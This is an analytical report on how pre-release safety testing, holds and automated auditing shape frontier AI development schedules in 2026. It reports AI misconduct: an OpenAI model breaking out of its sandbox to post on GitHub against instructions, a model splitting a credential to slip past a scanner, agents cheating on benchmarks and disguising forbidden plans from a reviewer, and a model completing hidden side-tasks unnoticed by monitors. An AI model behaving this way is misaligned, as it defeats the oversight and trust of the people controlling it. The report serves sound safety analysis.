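- With 60 runs at a time instead of 30, the total falls by one day, to 14.
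- With ten reviewers instead of five, it falls by two days, to 13.
- With unlimited computing and unlimited reviewers, it falls to 11 days. The remaining time goes to preparation, to the fix and the steps that must follow it, and to finishing the report.

An AI monitor that people could trust to read transcripts alone would save at most three days here, since each of the two reviews would still count as a day.

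The rate limit can change which step takes the longest. If the evaluator shares a connection and can run only ten tasks at once, the first runs take six days instead of two, and the total rises to 19 days. Running the tasks then takes seven days, longer than reading does, so more computing would help more than more reviewers.

Longer tasks also make running them the largest part of the evaluation time. If each run took 48 hours instead of eight, and the original limit of 30 runs at once still applied, the first runs would take 12 days, the second runs would take two days, and the whole evaluation would take 26 days. More computing could shorten the first runs to two days but no further, because each run would still take 48 hours.

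### What three weeks leaves out

The example schedule takes up three weeks using only existing tasks and allowing for only one fault. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually don't have time to design new methods, adapt old ones, build a scaffold for the specific model or rerun failed tests. Such evaluators can use public benchmarks, basic prompting and existing red-teaming methods, which often reveal only the obvious vulnerabilities.

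This argument is based on published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. Nobody appears to have given similar evaluators different amounts of time and compared what they found. Charnock and colleagues also assume that an evaluator's staff stays the same size, so more time means more hours of expert work. Hiring more people could therefore provide part of the benefit they attribute to time, though the schedule above suggests that this has limits.

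They also suggest that deeper access can partly make up for a short window. For example, a developer could share log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next piece of text. Testers could then estimate the model's performance from fewer samples. But they would need time to learn to use the new access, and a long technical file helps little if they have no time to read it.

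Longer windows have drawbacks too. The developer's staff have to supervise the work for longer, and the release may slip. The model may also change so much over 20 business days that the tested version no longer resembles the released one.

Some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The published access windows up to April 2026 don't show a clear decline. The testers may have meant newer models, or evaluations with unpublished dates. Chan blamed short windows and limited access partly on the arrangement being voluntary, since evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies that give them access.

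### The cost of harder tests

Preparing a new test can take much longer than running it. According to Rein, creating tasks is the most expensive and difficult part of METR's time-horizon work. METR also pays skilled people to attempt the tasks so it can measure how long they take a human. Rein estimated that these attempts cost at least tens of thousands of dollars for METR's main set of tasks, and possibly low hundreds of thousands. He expected them to cost much more for tasks that last weeks or months.

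METR is already approaching that point. In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described even its expanded suite as nearly *saturated*, meaning that the best models solve so many of its tasks that their scores no longer distinguish them well. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR's update that month added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. When a program can't do the scoring, people have to review every run, not only the suspicious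 ones.

Cybersecurity tests can also require buying information about unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked his company for a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models would find and exploit serious flaws of this kind. To build it responsibly, he said, EquiStamp would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for information about each flaw, in a market where governments such as Russia's and North Korea's also bid. Axios also reported that larger tests were using so much computing that some were becoming too expensive to build.

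Evaluators can do most of this preparation before a model is ready, so it need not lengthen the testing stage. But if a model unexpectedly saturates the existing tests, evaluators are unlikely to produce good replacements in one or two weeks.

### A trial too long for a release window

Some tests take months because people have to learn and do physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work. The trial had 153 participants with minimal laboratory experience; 77 could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 could use only the internet. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

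The laboratory work ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. This period was twice as long as METR's 28 days with GPT-5, the longest testing period with published dates for a single evaluator. If every participant had attended every session, they would have worked almost 24,000 hours in total, nearly five times the hours OpenAI counted for outside testers and experts on GPT-5.

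A bigger laboratory could have taken more participants at once, but this would not have made each person's work much faster. The procedures had many steps and ran over several days. For the cell culture task, participants had to keep cells healthy through three rounds of growth. They could work on several tasks in parallel, but had to meet certain conditions before starting some of them.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but it fell just short of statistical significance. A later analysis of the pooled results estimated that AI assistance made success on a typical task about 1.4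 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Eight weeks and 153 people were therefore not enough to show whether the models helped a little, a lot or not at all, and a shorter or smaller trial would probably have shown even less.

Analysis and writing took almost six more months, and the paper is dated February 18, 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-5 two weeks before the laboratory work ended, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 by the time the paper appeared. The Forum suggests running such studies periodically to estimate the risk from AI models in general, then applying the results to representative models. A developer assessing a new model would then have evidence from a real laboratory, but that evidence would come from older models.

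## Does testing hold up the next model, or only the public release?

Testing before a release usually delays only that release. Large developers keep building the next model in the meantime, and their staff often already use the one being tested. In 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI also held back internal use and training, which can delay later models. They usually said they needed better safeguards or security, and only sometimes more tests.

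### The same three weeks on two schedules

Delaying one model is different from releasing models less often. Suppose a developer needs 12 weeks to develop each model and 3 weeks to test it. It can start on the next model when testing of the current one begins, or wait for the results. The table gives the week each model comes out, counting from the start of work on the first.

| Model | No testing | Next model starts during testing | Next model waits for results |
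|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Second | 24 | 27 | 30 |
| Third | 36 | 39 | 45 |
| Tenth | 120 | 123 | 150 |
| **Weeks between releases** | **12** | **12** | **15** |

If development of the next model overlaps with testing, every model comes out three weeks later than it would without testing, but releases stay 12 weeks apart. If development waits until testing ends, releases are 15 weeks apart and the delays add up, so the tenth model is 30 weeks late. In the first year, a developer that overlaps the work releases four models, and one that waits releases three.

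In some cases, work on the next model waits for only the first part of testing. If development takes *D* weeks and that part takes *s* weeks, the interval between models is *D* + *s* weeks. A one-day check that must finish before work on the next model starts adds one day to every interval, even if the remaining tests take three weeks.

This assumes that the developer has enough staff and computing power to do both jobs at once. If testing takes engineers or chips away from development, work on the next model slows down even if nobody has paused it. Very long tests can also limit how often the developer releases models. If a single team tests one model at a time and spends 14 weeks on each, the developer cannot release models less than 14 weeks apart, however quickly it builds them.

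Researchers also use current models to help build new ones. If they can't use a new model until it passes its tests, they can keep using the old one, so development continues but may be slower.

### Developers usually overlap the work

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only three weeks after Fable 5.1, and METR had access to Opus 5.5 for two weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its stock market listing prospectus that training a frontier model can take weeks or months. The company must therefore have been developing Opus 5.5 well before it released Fable 5.1. The two belong to different product lines, so one wasn't necessarily built on the other, but Anthropic's development work clearly didn't stop while Fable 5.1 was being tested.

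Anthropic also built a successor to Claude Mythos Preview while withholding that model from general release. In the model's April 2026 system card, Anthropic wrote that it was developing its next generation of general-access models and their safeguards. In June it released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it describes as two configurations of a new model.

OpenAI had also planned large training runs for future versions of GPT-6 Astra before it released the first version, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

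Developers don't publish full schedules, so this is an inference from release dates and company statements. The overlap may also be incomplete, because what a developer learns from testing one model can change how it trains the next. But none of these cases suggests that a developer routinely stops work on the next model until the current one has passed its pre-release tests.

### Risks that begin before release

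If staff use a model for weeks or months before the public gets it, a test timed to the release comes too late for some risks. METR, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, made this argument in January 2025. It named OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks, as well as its own past work, among efforts that focused on testing before public release. That approach suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who use them. METR described three ways in which an AI model could harm the wider public while it was still inside the company:

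- Someone could steal the weights and use the model to do harm.
- Employees could misuse the model.
- The model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company.

A model's weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, and ending training does not remove that risk, although a company can stop harm from internal use by switching the model off. For this reason, METR wanted developers to secure their existing weights before building more powerful models. It also asked them to monitor internal use, disclose more about unreleased models and, at a minimum, test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. METR still thought pre-deployment testing was probably necessary, but not enough on its own.

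OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gave real examples of what METR had said could happen, from an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its results on GitHub.

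OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and later used it. No serious harm followed. However, withdrawing the model could not undo the spread of the method, and a test just before public release would have come too late to prevent it.

### What companies check before internal use

Anthropic used to let staff use a new checkpoint as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour alignment review before the model could work in internal tools such as Claude Code, where it can act on the company's systems. Anthropic restricted the model to a small group during that time, while a team ran about a dozen light assessments in parallel. The team:

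- ran a scaled-up automated audit of the model's behaviour;
- tested a variant altered to suppress evaluation awareness;
- checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities;
- replayed a week of real prompts from the company's internal coding work; and
- tried to get the model to steal its own weights.

Research leaders reviewed the team's recommendation before allowing wider use. The review found no coherent misaligned goals, and the model refused to help with the theft. But the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side-tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes made up steps in its work. Anthropic went ahead, and staff began using the model on February 24.

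The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only when staff used the model more widely under monitoring. Anthropic blamed this partly on testing too few long tasks and partly on the deadline, which encouraged the team to look for obvious failures. Safety also conflicted with coverage, since a small group of testers cannot put a model in as many situations as a whole company can. Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models, with practice runs on earlier checkpoints.

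The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights Anthropic's statement that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. So Anthropic's own staff worked with riskier versions of the model than its outside partners later received. A one-day review hardly affects the model cycle, but this one was only a coarse check.

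OpenAI's strictest rules depend on a model's abilities. The company says that one of its routes for handling models at the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, covers internal development as well as external release. After deciding that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*. The monitoring had previously covered only evaluations and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving scores.

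OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour, so a company should start with limited, monitored use and be ready to stop it. This is compatible with METR's advice to test before *widespread* internal use. But the first users then become part of the test, and the contest entry shows that even limited use can have effects outside the company.

### What the companies held back in 2026

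The 2026 holds affected releases, internal use and training, sometimes at the same company within a few weeks.

| Company and model | What it held back | Length | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos-class models | General release | February to June | Cyber safeguards not ready |
| OpenAI, long-horizon model | Internal use | Not stated; over by July | Model got around restrictions |
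| OpenAI, Astra and other models | Some frontier training | Two weeks | Security of training systems |
| OpenAI, future versions of Astra | Larger reinforcement learning runs | More than two weeks; a large run restarted August 28 | Higher safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Release | "A certain number of weeks" | Training pause, then extra safety work |
| OpenAI, its latest models | Training, in September | Until confident in new safeguards | Agents acted outside their limits |
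| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October release | No new date reported | Model did not reliably stay within its permitted tasks |
| Anthropic, new frontier models | General release | Until misuse classifiers improve | Classifiers below the required standard |
| Anthropic, one frontier model | Full internal use | Not stated | More testing, monitoring and controls |
| Anthropic, next base model | Pre-training | At least six weeks, from November to January | Security of weights, and alignment |

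The Mythos hold has the clearest dates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company first had Mythos-class models in February but waited until June to make them generally available, so that it could strengthen cyber safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, quotes him as saying that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. Staff had the first version at least 97 days before the public could use any model of this class. The model released in June was new, so the four-month gap is how long the public waited for this level of ability, not how long one finished model sat unused. The delay was voluntary, since Anthropic's scaling policy did not require it.

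OpenAI's long-horizon model was not publicly available, so pausing it affected only the company's own work. OpenAI had restored limited access by July 20. It said this happened "several weeks ago" but gave no date for the start or end of the pause.

Astra's delay began after other OpenAI models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks to improve its security. On August 7, it announced stricter controls on Astra because of the model's cyber abilities, and a White House official confirmed that the company had told the government it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson later told Fortune (2026) that the pause had delayed the release first, and that the company had then taken extra time for safety.

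Axios suggested that OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing progress on one of its own models because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had already restricted Mythos for similar reasons, but that decision limited who could use the model and did not stop development of the next one. OpenAI delayed training itself, keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. That run was still waiting on August 18, when OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and a large run restarted ten days later. Some other Astra work stayed on hold until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems.

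A pause in training can slow research, and OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites and said OpenAI would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Later that month, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, but cancelling a release need not slow research.

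Anthropic announced three holds on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that companies need to slow down enough to do it safely. Press accounts differ on which hold lasts six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that it is the hold on the public release. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, and Scripps News report that it is the hold on pre-training the next model. Their version also fits the dates, since six weeks from November 30 falls in January. The hold on general releases instead lasts until classifiers against misuse improve.

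### How much a training delay slows later models

A late start to pre-training is more likely to postpone the next model than a late release is, because most of the later work can't begin until pre-training is finished. If everything else takes as long as planned, starting pre-training six weeks late makes the next model and each one built after it six weeks late. But the delay lengthens only one interval between models. To lengthen every interval, Anthropic would have to repeat the delay for each model, as it would with the 14-day wait it plans to try before using new models in capabilities research.

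Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. The effect could be smaller if Anthropic uses the time to prepare the training run better. It could also be larger, because the company is moving staff to safety and security work. According to Mathur, Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical staff, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others. Some of them would otherwise have been working on the next model, so the transfers could slow development even after pre-training starts.

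### Time for tests and time for repairs

Much of a hold can go to repairs, as it did in the long-horizon pause. Limited use of the model revealed problems that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed. The company then wrote new evaluations based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole course of the model's work, because individual steps could look harmless. In one case, the model had split an access credential into two pieces to get it past a security scanner.

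OpenAI tested the repairs by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. The company hasn't said how long each step took, but running the tests was only one part of the work.

The Mythos and November release holds were also mainly for repairs, as both depended on better safeguards. Anthropic's limits on internal use combined further testing with stronger monitoring. The pre-training delay did not follow from a failed test, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The work included separate computing clusters for the most sensitive models. Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

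Faster testing would therefore have shortened most of these holds only a little. If Anthropic had spent three weeks of the Mythos hold on tests and could have done them in one, the hold of about four months would have been at most two weeks shorter. It is still reasonable to count the repairs as part of the delay caused by testing, because a developer that never looked for the problems would not have stopped to fix them. But shortening the repairs requires better safeguards earlier, which quicker evaluations don't provide.

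Sometimes a company has to suspend testing. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that four Anthropic models reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, because a mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic suspended some pre-release cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. Such delays would lengthen the testing stage without adding any testing.

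### Dates that outsiders cannot check

Anyone can check when a model became public, but most of the other dates come only from the companies. According to the blog Tech Trenches, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pre-training or will see the day it begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment work is good enough to proceed.

The prospectus, filed on October 26, offers some support for Anthropic's account. In it, the company said it had recently delayed pre-training by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches, though highly critical of the company, believes Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The delay was therefore public five weeks before Amodei's essay brought it press coverage.

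Developers have reasons to publicise their restraint. Anthropic announced the hold on new releases three weeks after it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. That timing doesn't contradict the announcement, but it makes the hold's effect hard to measure. An outsider would need to know which models Anthropic had planned to release next, and when.

OpenAI's holds are no easier to verify. The White House official confirmed that OpenAI planned to delay Astra but did not confirm for how long, and the company said only "a certain number of weeks".

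Embedded evaluators might eventually be able to confirm such dates. Anthropic has brought in METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture with what Amodei calls "employee-like access". Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the arrangement but argues that developers are not providing the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. To verify a delay, an evaluator would need to see both the original and revised schedules and be free to publish the dates.

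## Would automated research shorten the testing stage?

Automated research would probably shorten testing, but by less than it shortens development. AI models already write test scenarios, attack other models, read transcripts and look for ways to fix known faults. But they cannot make a long run finish sooner, speed up a laboratory trial or take responsibility for a release. If development speeds up more than testing does, testing will take up a larger share of each model cycle, even though it is faster than before.

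### How much faster development has become

METR's November 2026 investigation of Anthropic gives the best public estimate of how much faster the company's models are improving. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its main conclusion that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

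METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Researchers told METR that AI mostly assisted them and seldom made contributions on its own. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

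The estimate of twofold progress has weaknesses too. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But METR thought automating more research tasks could speed up progress further.

Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling overall progress by making staff more productive would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed this, arguing that a 40-fold acceleration of labour would much more than double progress. METR's finding fits Redwood's position better, since progress roughly doubled while even generous estimates by staff put their productivity gain at no more than 12-fold. But AI may not account for all of the doubling.

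Anthropic could double its rate of improvement without halving development time, by releasing models at the same intervals and making each one a bigger advance. Dates from inside the company are more useful for estimating development time. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, in August–September and in September–October, or one every month to month and a half. Each probably took longer than that to build, because work on different models can overlap.

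### Testing's growing share

Suppose a developer spends 90 days developing a model and then 21 days testing it, and starts on the next model only when testing ends. The cycle lasts 111 days, and testing takes 19% of it. If AI cuts development to 30 days and testing still takes 21 days, the cycle falls to 51 days and testing takes 41% of it.

| Development (days) | Testing (days) | Whole cycle (days) | Testing's share | Speed-up of the cycle |
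|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 21 | 111 | 19% | 1 |
| 45 | 21 | 66 | 32% | 1.7 times |
| 30 | 21 | 51 | 41% | 2.2 times |
| 30 | 15 | 45 | 33% | 2.5 times |
| 30 | 7 | 37 | 19% | 3 times |

Making development three times as fast makes the whole cycle only 2.2 times as fast. A threefold gain overall would also require cutting testing to a third of its length, or seven days. The 15-day row uses the earlier worked schedule with unlimited computing and reviewers, which took 11 working days, or about 15 calendar days.

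The same problem arises inside development when AI speeds up coding but not the work around it. METR (2026) published a July note by Thomas Kwa, one of its researchers, with a general formula for this. Let β be the share of time that researchers spent on coding before they had AI, *g* the speed-up of an hour's coding, and σ a measure of how easily extra code can make up for less of the other work. The overall speed-up is then

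*U* = [β*g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

If extra code cannot make up for other work at all, σ is 0 and the formula becomes *U* = 1/(β/*g* + 1 − β). This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. When the formula is applied to development instead of coding, β is 90/111 and *g* is 3, which gives the 2.2 in the table. Even instant development would make the cycle only 5.3 times as fast, since 21 days of testing would remain.

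Kwa's model leaves open how far coding can substitute for researchers' other work. One reader of the version on the forum LessWrong pointed out that if other work took half of researchers' time and nothing could replace it, code output could at most double. Yet Kwa starts from an eightfold increase in code output per contributor at Anthropic. Either some of the other work can be replaced, or staff already spent nearly all their time coding, or much of the new code does not advance the research. Kwa presents the assumptions and conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

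The calculation changes when developers work on the next model while testing the current one, as they usually do, because testing then delays each release without making releases less frequent. However, the faster development is, the more progress developers make on the next model during 21 days of testing. If development takes 90 days, the next model is 23% finished when the tested one is released, compared with 70% if development takes 30 days.

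If development becomes faster than testing, models start to queue. If a new model is ready every 14 days and one team needs 21 days to test each, the second model waits 7 days for its tests to start and the third waits 14. The developer then has to add testers, leave some models untested or test them for less time.

### How an automated audit works

Automated auditing tools do work that human testers would otherwise do one conversation at a time. The best-known is Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), which Anthropic released as open source in October 2025. It uses one AI model as an auditor, another as a judge, and the model under test as the target.

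A researcher begins with a *seed*, a short instruction describing what to look for. A hypothetical seed might be: find out whether the target will hide an accounting error when its manager asks it to. The audit then goes as follows:

1. The auditor invents a setting, such as a company with a finance department, and writes the target's background instructions.
2. It plays the user, and also makes up the results when the target uses a tool, such as the contents of a file the target opens.
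3. It changes its approach according to the target's replies. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
4. The judge scores the finished transcript against a fixed set of criteria, such as deception or excessive flattery.
5. People read the transcripts that the judge found most worrying.

Anthropic's researchers say they built Petri, an open-source tool for automated safety audits, because the behaviours of modern systems are too many and too complex for people to test by hand, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. Anthropic first tried it on 14 frontier models with 111 seeds, and has used it on Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Petri is now a joint project of Meridian Labs and UK AISI's red team and includes more than 170 seeds, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

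*Petri* saves a lot of time on a single hypothesis. Anthropic said when announcing it that researchers could test a hypothesis "in minutes" instead of building an environment and talking to the model by hand. This does not show how many days Petri takes off a release. People still have to choose the seeds, check whether the judge was right and decide what a bad transcript means.

Simulation has drawbacks. Invented surroundings can trigger evaluation awareness, so Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and several changes to make audits more realistic. Invented tools also lack the software flaws of real ones. The OpenAI model that posted to GitHub first spent an hour breaking out of a real sandbox, and an auditor that makes up the tools' replies could easily miss the kind of flaw that let the model escape.

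### Writing, attacking and reading

AI can help write the tests. In 2025, Anthropic built three auditing agents and described them in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. In trials, the agents at least sometimes succeeded in uncovering hidden goals, building safety evaluations and finding concerning behaviours. Anthropic then used them to help audit frontier models.

Attacks on safeguards are well suited to automation, because an attacker can try many variations and often see at once whether one worked. In 2025, Microsoft used software to scale its tests of GPT-5 to almost a million conversations. People are still useful for inventing new kinds of attack and for judging whether an answer that got past the safeguards would help someone do harm.

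In the worked schedule, automation could save the most time on reading transcripts. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR's monitor left people only 7% of the runs to read, which helps only if the other runs contain little that matters. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a more direct test. METR gave AI agents a hidden second task alongside an ordinary one and used another model to flag agents that were pursuing it. The monitor's accuracy depended on its strength relative to the agent's. This is a problem before a release, because a developer testing its most capable model may have no stronger model to read the transcripts.

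### Repairing known faults: the August 2026 study

Fixing a problem often takes longer than testing for it, so automating the fixes could save more time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten kinds of unwanted behaviour to reduce. The work came from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
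|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request when an attacker disguises it |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in data or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
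| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Each run began with four agents surveying earlier research. Five automated researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel on one failure. They proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper, trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and received its scores. They could read one another's results before trying again. A run lasted up to 48 hours.

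Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed. For example, a method that raises a model from 60% to 80% on a benchmark closes half the gap. They combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

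For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains mostly held up in Petri audits, and they carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But the faults did not disappear. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the full set-up closed 23% to 29% of the gap.

The human comparison group was 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They spent up to eight hours on each idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour in model use, excluding the cost of the chip, while each person received $150 an hour.

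The comparison favored the agents. They could revise their ideas repeatedly, while the people never saw how theirs performed. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check, so the agents had very little to beat. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents searching for promising methods, and people refining what the agents find.

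They also ran 30 searches that started from a human idea and 30 that did not, and found similar results. This suggests the agents did not need a person to set their direction, at least for faults that earlier papers had covered well. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach.

Another experiment came closer to a real release. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, and needed only about 2,400 training examples.

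Sixty hours is short enough to fit into most testing windows. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the Petri score, so that score is weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. In the main experiments, Petri served as a separate check. A developer that uses Petri for repairs would need another audit to check whether they worked. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks.

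The method also needs a fault that researchers can already measure. OpenAI first had to write new evaluations for its long-horizon model, and automated researchers would have had nothing to optimise until those existed. Even with good tests, some failures may appear only after the model has worked for days, so an agent that can otherwise try a method every half-hour might get only a few attempts a week.

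### When a model helps to judge itself

In the August study, Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and reviewed the cases of suspected cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of the agents that cheated had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others had built training data that imitated the benchmark, or had disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it.

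None of the 39 cheating attempts became a method that Chen and colleagues reported. But the 2.4% rate includes only the cheating that Opus 4.8 found in work by Opus 4.8, so the true rate could be higher. The model may fail to recognise some tricks as cheating, both when doing the research and when checking it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring or select only its successful runs.

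They also included protections that did not depend on the model's judgement. The operating system blocked the agents from accessing the hidden test data, a separate program did the scoring, and each agent had to finalize the description of its method before seeing the result. Developers can use the same protections in a release test, but they work best where a correct answer is easy to define.

Outside evaluators sometimes rely on the same models. For example, Claude checked the mathematics in Kwa's note and no second person did, even though the note is about how much Claude helps Anthropic. Readers can easily find an error in a short derivation, but not a faulty judgement spread across thousands of transcripts.

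Honest mistakes in automated research could lead a developer to believe that an unsafe model is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a chain in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. A model with aims of its own might sabotage the work, or nobody might find a way to align the successor, though in that case people would at least know they had failed. The paper concentrates on a third danger, that the research looks convincing but contains an error that neither the people nor the agents notice.

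Bowkis and colleagues' argument depends on how much alignment work involves loosely defined problems where even experts struggle to check an answer. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose the opposite kind of problem, where a benchmark can score the answer. Their results therefore neither refute Bowkis and colleagues nor show that the danger is present in ordinary release tests. The results do suggest first automating the work that a benchmark can score.

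### Work that stays slow

Long runs limit how much automation can shorten testing. If AI cut preparation, each of the two reviews, the repair and the final report in the worked schedule to one day each, those steps would take five days in total. With unlimited computing, each of the two rounds of runs would take only as long as a single run. The whole evaluation would then take seven days with eight-hour runs (counting each round as a day), nine with 48-hour runs and 19 with week-long runs. Longer tasks would therefore bring the evaluation back to nearly three weeks, even with almost perfect automation.

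Trials with people also have a minimum duration. The biology trial needed eight weeks of laboratory sessions, and auditing agents cannot make cells grow faster or a beginner learn in an afternoon. AI might have shortened the six months of analysis and writing that followed. Cheaper simulated tests could reduce the number of such trials, but only if researchers first compare the simulations with results from real people.

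Outside accountability also takes time, because it depends on people the developer does not control. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) is an assessment of Anthropic's reasoning, written for METR. The reviewers relied only on the company's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

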